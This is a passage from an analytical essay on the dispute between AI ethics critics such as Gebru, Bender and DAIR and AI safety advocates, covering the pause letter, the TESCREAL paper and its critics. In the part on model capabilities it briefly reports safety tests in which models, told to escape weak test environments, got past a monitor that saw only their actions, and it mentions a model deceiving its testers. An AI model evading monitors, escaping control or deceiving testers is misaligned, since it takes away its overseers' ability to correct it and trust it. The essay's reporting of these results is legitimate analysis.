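This is largely fair as history. Gender Shades, for example, came out of work on face analysis and discrimination law, not worries about superintelligence. But groups with different origins can still want the same law, as the table shows. Bender has since divided the debate differently. On KQED, the host described how *The AI Con*, Bender's book with the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR, distinguishes "boosters", who expect AI to bring a better future, from "doomers", who expect catastrophe. Bender and Hanna hold that both groups exaggerate what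 the technology can do.

### Did the signatories share the ideology?

In interviews and questionnaires, 37 experts who had signed the pause letter explained why. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. All thought companies were releasing powerful systems too fast and with too little testing. They worried about convincing falsehoods, lost jobs and the influence of large technology companies, and some raised the abusive working conditions of people who label data. Several of these concerns closely match those in the DAIR statement.

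This is good evidence against treating the signatures as support for longtermism. It is weaker evidence about everyone else who signed, since 37 people is a small sample and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually thoughtful or unusually uneasy about the letter. It is not evidence about the people who wrote the letter. Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of longtermism, and had said of the signatories only that they were dismayed to see so many computing professionals among them.

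Money is a more ordinary motive. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Mitchell said the letter promoted a story about AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI's claims deserve close scrutiny because of this donation, as do DAIR's because of its progressive funders.

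### Does talk of extinction distract people?

On 30 May 2023 the heads of several AI companies joined researchers in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker said it drew the attention of the public and regulators away from present harms. The argument is still common. Lennard (2026) made it about data centres and military AI in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September 2026.

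The claim about the public has been the easiest to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025, as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

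People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. If more worry about one danger meant less about another, reading about catastrophe would have reduced worry about immediate harms.

However, seeing a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. The more serious version of the claim is also about limited resources, such as grant money and days for parliamentary hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion and did not study funding, lawmakers' time or the space newspapers give to each subject. Someone could test these effects by tracking budgets and hearings before and after the spring of 2023. Until then, the claim looks wrong about ordinary people's concern and unproven about institutions.

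### Gebru's position in 2026

By autumn 2026 the executives of the leading AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe. Goodman (2026) recounts in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that several of them, including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, joined President Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said technology leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the real subject should be "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

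The White House agreement supports part of this, because voluntary standards are a form of self-regulation, which companies usually prefer to binding law. Gebru also had the same concern about responsibility in 2023. Eastmoney's *随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview from 10 October, has a headline urging people not to let companies use a "model out of control" as an excuse. But the charge of capture fits the companies better than it fits the pause letter, which called for a government moratorium, liability and new regulators.

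In a November podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she answers that she shouldn't be the one who has to prove it. She also said that she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change, and that he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

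She thinks such warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to defence contracts and to the planned stock market flotations of OpenAI and Anthropic, then added that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to float. Her explanation is hard to prove wrong because it covers both floating and not floating. It would be more convincing if it predicted something that we wouldn't also expect from people who sincerely feared AI.

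Other evidence from 2026 only partly fits the marketing theory. In July, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI down. Many of the signers probably own shares, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and it did not yet ask any company to slow down. But a warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it, and more than a thousand people at rival firms are unlikely to be coordinating a sales pitch. Bengio and many other academics who signed the 2023 call had no chatbot to sell.

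### How strong are the models?

The premise that companies exaggerate what AI can do has held up worst. As *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out, *Climbing towards NLU*, which Bender wrote with Alexander Koller in 2020, treated correctly completing "Three plus five equals" as beyond a model trained only on text. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which tasks computers can solve efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said the proof used a completely new construction. Whatever "understanding" means, a model that can do this does more than repeat its training text.

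"Faulty" and "unreliable" are still fair words for much of what the models do. A system that can prove a famous conjecture can still do badly on a research memo. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

The case against present harms still holds after all of this, because it never depended on models being weak. Police can arrest the wrong man whether the program they rely on is good or bad, and a worker's wage stays the same however capable the chatbot becomes. FAccT, the conference that published "Stochastic Parrots", made this argument in a 2023 statement signed by more than 250 members of its community, citing research on the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". Stronger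 models also add to Gebru's worry about concentrated power, because their owners can do more with them.

Gebru dismisses future risk mostly by arguing that the powerful AI people fear is a fantasy, and that argument gets weaker as the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Someone could accept that AI is powerful and still put present harms first because they are certain, or argue that people will keep even very capable systems under control.

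Independent safety reviews give her some support for now. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. A sceptic might object that METR was set up to look for this kind of danger, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found cause for concern. It reported in December that recent models, when told to escape from weak test environments, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These were staged tests, and no model has come close to ending civilisation. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, their rapid improvement is a reason to keep checking.

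## What does the TESCREAL paper claim, and what do its critics answer?

The 2023 statement had briefly blamed longtermism for the pause letter. Gebru made the full case in April 2024 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper written with the philosopher Émile P. Torres and published in the online journal First Monday. Torres had spent years among longtermists and is now an "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The two wanted to explain why some very rich companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks.

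In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Gebru said she had set out to write about eugenics and AGI. The same people kept turning up in so many movements that she and Torres could hardly get to the point, so they made an acronym out of seven of them:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to remake their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
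- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in outlook, which believed in limitless growth, intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism: AI that improves itself will soon overtake people and transform the world, and we should help this happen.
- Cosmism, in its modern form: posthumans and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community around the website LessWrong that tries to reason better, and many of whose members concluded that AI matters most.
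- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can with limited resources.
- Longtermism: the concern for the far future that Gebru and her co-authors had criticised in 2023.

### From eugenics to the AGI companies

Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres relied on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good for tracing who influenced whom but much less useful for finding out how many members hold a given view.

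The argument begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to stop others. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see a second wave of eugenics in the movement that grew up around genetic engineering and hoped to improve people within a single generation.

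The link through Huxley is solid, but the other movements are less directly connected. Effective altruism, for example, started with global poverty and connects to Huxley mainly through the people it shares with transhumanism. The two waves also differ morally, because the worst thing about the first was coercion, and most transhumanists want enhancement to be a choice. Torres replied at the Truthdig event that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, but that prediction needs evidence of its own.

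Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. They point to messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and to approving citations of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that took points off a candidate with an IQ of 100. These ugly examples show that such views had a place in the movements. Showing that the views are widespread would require comparing members with, say, other engineers.

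The evidence about people and money is the best in the paper. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, follows the funding:

| Company | Founded | Early money |
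|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn; its founders won over Thiel after a conference on the singularity |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others; later $30 million from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $704 million within a year, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist |

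Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. So these ideas clearly helped to create the companies, though some of the links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

It is harder to show that ideology still drives the race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An investor could want those profits without ever having heard of Cosmism. Torres still thinks ideology comes first, and in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* presents the framework as an account of the race's "root causes".

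Gebru and Torres call promises of paradise and warnings of doom two sides of the same coin. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who takes this calculation seriously has a reason to build a safe AGI before anyone else builds a dangerous one, and to treat most present suffering as small. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that for some purposes we may "simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first hundred years.

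Gebru thinks Musk fits the pattern. At the Truthdig event, she said that he predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company, then starts his own. She also said he announced xAI the day after the pause letter. According to Globaia, he founded it three months after signing, which still looks awkward for him but fits her argument less well. Yudkowsky fits the pattern much less well than Musk because he wants nobody to build AGI.

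Finally, Gebru and Torres list harms. Giant datasets are too big for anyone to check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Large companies also crowd out small ones. The technology chief of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although research from 2023 found that the big models did badly in those languages. Models have changed a lot since then, so that comparison needs repeating. Reporters and researchers can document these harms, but a company with no interest in posthumans could cause all of them in pursuit of profit, so they are weak evidence that the ideology is to blame.

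### The engineering argument

One of the paper's arguments does not depend on its historical claims. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is meant to do. Gebru and Torres point out that a system meant for any task in any setting has no such description, so nobody can design tests to determine what people should and shouldn't use it for. They call such systems "unscoped" and therefore unsafe, and they urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped" ones.

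Definitions of AGI give the TESCREAL paper some support. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", while the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes an algorithm "for learning and acting in any environment". A tester would not know where to begin from either definition. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) complain that the definitions mostly suit the people offering them.

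The makers of a program that detects crop disease, by contrast, can choose the crop and the diseases, photograph healthy and infected leaves where farmers will use the program, and count the infections it misses. If it fails in poor light, they can fix it or warn the farmers.

Meta advertised Galactica, a general system for scientific text, as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". During its three-day public demonstration, users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. Meta would not have found this problem by testing the summaries, however thoroughly, because the users were asking for something else.

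The natural reply is that people can test general systems by capability and by use. Testers can measure what a model can do, whatever its makers intended. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the UK's AI Security Institute checks whether a model can evade a monitor. Anyone who wants a model for a particular job can also test it on that job. A hospital could compare a chatbot's summaries of patients' notes with its own doctors' summaries.

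This refutes the claim that nobody can test a general system, but not the weaker claim that nobody can test one well enough to release it for every use at once. Capability tests find the dangers that somebody thought to look for. A computer chip is general-purpose too, but its makers can specify what each instruction should do, and nobody can write an equivalent list for a language model. By testing the chatbot for one job, the hospital has also turned it into roughly the well-scoped tool that Gebru and Torres recommend, at its own expense instead of the developer's.

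None of this depends on eugenics. An enthusiastic transhumanist could accept it, and it would hold if Galton had never lived.

### Objections to the bundle

The fullest reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, came from inside the bundle. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, wrote it for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the concept is useful for showing what opponents have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will get very strange very quickly. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who fight constantly but take liberal democracy for granted.

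Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share these assumptions as if they shared a creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Torres answers in Religion News Service that this is a family dispute among people who "share most everything else", including the goal of a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Torres even includes effective accelerationism, the movement to build AI as fast as possible, although it has no letter in the acronym.

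That answer defends the bundle but makes it less informative. If it contains both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up, you can't infer from someone's membership what they want governments to do next year. You may still learn something about what they hope for in a thousand years, but most of the public argument is about near-term policy.

Brennan also accuses Torres of taking thought experiments out of context. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for 50 years or to give an unimaginable number of people a speck of dust in the eye, and he answered that the dust specks would be worse. Torres treats this as a sign of how such people reason. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely invent repugnant cases to find where their principles fail. People who fear AI generally expect it within decades and don't base their argument on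 a one-in-a-billion chance. Large effective altruist funders also split their money between present and future people.

This is mostly persuasive, since a puzzle about dust specks is not a policy. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that "there, of course, comes the danger". Outsiders can reasonably ask which conclusions they will act on.

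Brennan spends much of the essay attacking Torres's other writings, including calls to end economic growth and perhaps all technological innovation. She makes a good case that this would be disastrous for poor and disabled people. But that argument doesn't answer the First Monday paper, which Torres co-wrote and which recommends building more useful technology, such as translation tools.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, objected from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they called the idea a conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They criticized the acronym again in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" seems the wrong name, because the grants, conferences and books are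 public and Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on a secret plot. The charge of incompatibility is stronger, because transhumanism had socialist forebears, such as the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, as well as free-market Extropians, and an account that runs from Galton to Silicon Valley doesn't easily accommodate the socialists.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same point with a joke: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." Gebru has a partial answer. She said at the Truthdig event that she hadn't known what Cosmism was either until she read the first book on AGI. One of its editors, Ben Goertzel, later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and his stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Cosmism is therefore in the acronym because of one man's part in the history, which is a fair reason to discuss Goertzel but doesn't make Habryka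 his ally.

In May 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the account "is highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He blamed the shortage of serious discussion on the authors' habit of attacking critics on social media. Torres said the concept was fairly new and scholars were increasingly using it. Torres added that whether it was polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and "often racist".

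Torres defended the tone but did not address the missing history, which is the more serious half of the complaint. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, more than 30 years before the Extropians organised. Gebru also says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create the methods behind today's models, came from outside the bundle. That leaves the narrower claim that the bundle took up an old ambition and helped turn it into well-funded companies, which the table above supports fairly well.

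### What an idea's origins can show

Even if the whole lineage is correct, it would not show whether AI could escape human control. Galton also gave statistics the ideas of correlation and regression, which fairness researchers use, and we judge those methods by whether they work. A forecast about AI should likewise be judged on evidence about AI systems and their makers.

An idea's origins can be a good reason to re-examine it. Early eugenicists treated intelligence as one quantity that ranks people from low to high. If AGI researchers adopted this view without examining it, their talk of a machine "smarter than any human" may be confused. A critic can use this history to decide where to look for a mistake, but she still has to show that there is one, for instance with evidence that machines' abilities don't rise together as the forecasts assume.

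A movement's origins in eugenics do not prove that its present prejudices come from them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, states that the goal of AGI is rooted in eugenics and that "as a result" racism, sexism and other such attitudes remain widespread in the movement. But sexism is also common in technology companies with no transhumanist past, as Gebru said of Google, so her own experience suggests another explanation.

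People also tend to apply claims about a movement to its individual members. The TESCREAL paper includes a caveat that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these views, but this is easily lost when other people retell the argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, describes Gebru and Torres as having traced the roots of "the AI safety movement". That movement includes many people who don't work for an AGI company and some who want to close all such companies. An engineer can join a safety team because she has seen a model deceive its testers, without sharing Bostrom's views on space.

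### One standard for both sides

Critics of AI ethics often infer its aims from its ties to progressive foundations, its left-wing allies and its political vocabulary. Gebru and Torres use a similar method when they infer the aims of AGI's backers from shared funders, shared conferences and old mailing lists. Anyone who says that a grant from the Open Society Foundations doesn't make DAIR's findings partisan should also say that a grant from Open Philanthropy doesn't make a safety researcher's findings longtermist.

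The method is also too easy to turn against the people who use it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to twentieth-century theological arguments about Christian hopes for a coming golden age. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether OpenAI mistreats its workers. Any side can make religious comparisons just as easily. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" of people who fear AI. According to Torres, Andreessen belongs to the same secular religion as they do.

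Gebru's remarks about Bengio show the problem with this. She said in 2023 that he was never part of the bundle, but that he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode". She wondered whether scientists take up such views to feel important. She did not consider that Bengio might have found an argument convincing. Her supporters would rightly object if someone explained her work on face analysis this way.

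The two cases differ somewhat, because Gebru and Torres are partly explaining why organisations chose a goal, and motives are the right evidence for that. They can quote founders who said what they wanted. Motives are much less relevant when someone uses them to dismiss a finding, as when a critic rejects an error rate because the researcher is left-wing. Some people in AI ethics reason in the same way. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes researchers who think the influence of these ideologies undermines the legitimacy of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

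A study like Gender Shades is also easier to check than a forecast of the end of the world, because anyone can rerun it. Readers of such forecasts have to rely more on the forecasters' judgment, so it is fair to ask who pays the forecasters and what they hope for. The two sides also differ in power. DAIR's starting budget was less than one per cent of what Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic. People who spend that much on a technology that affects everybody should expect more questions about their reasons, but the standard of proof for the answers should be the same.
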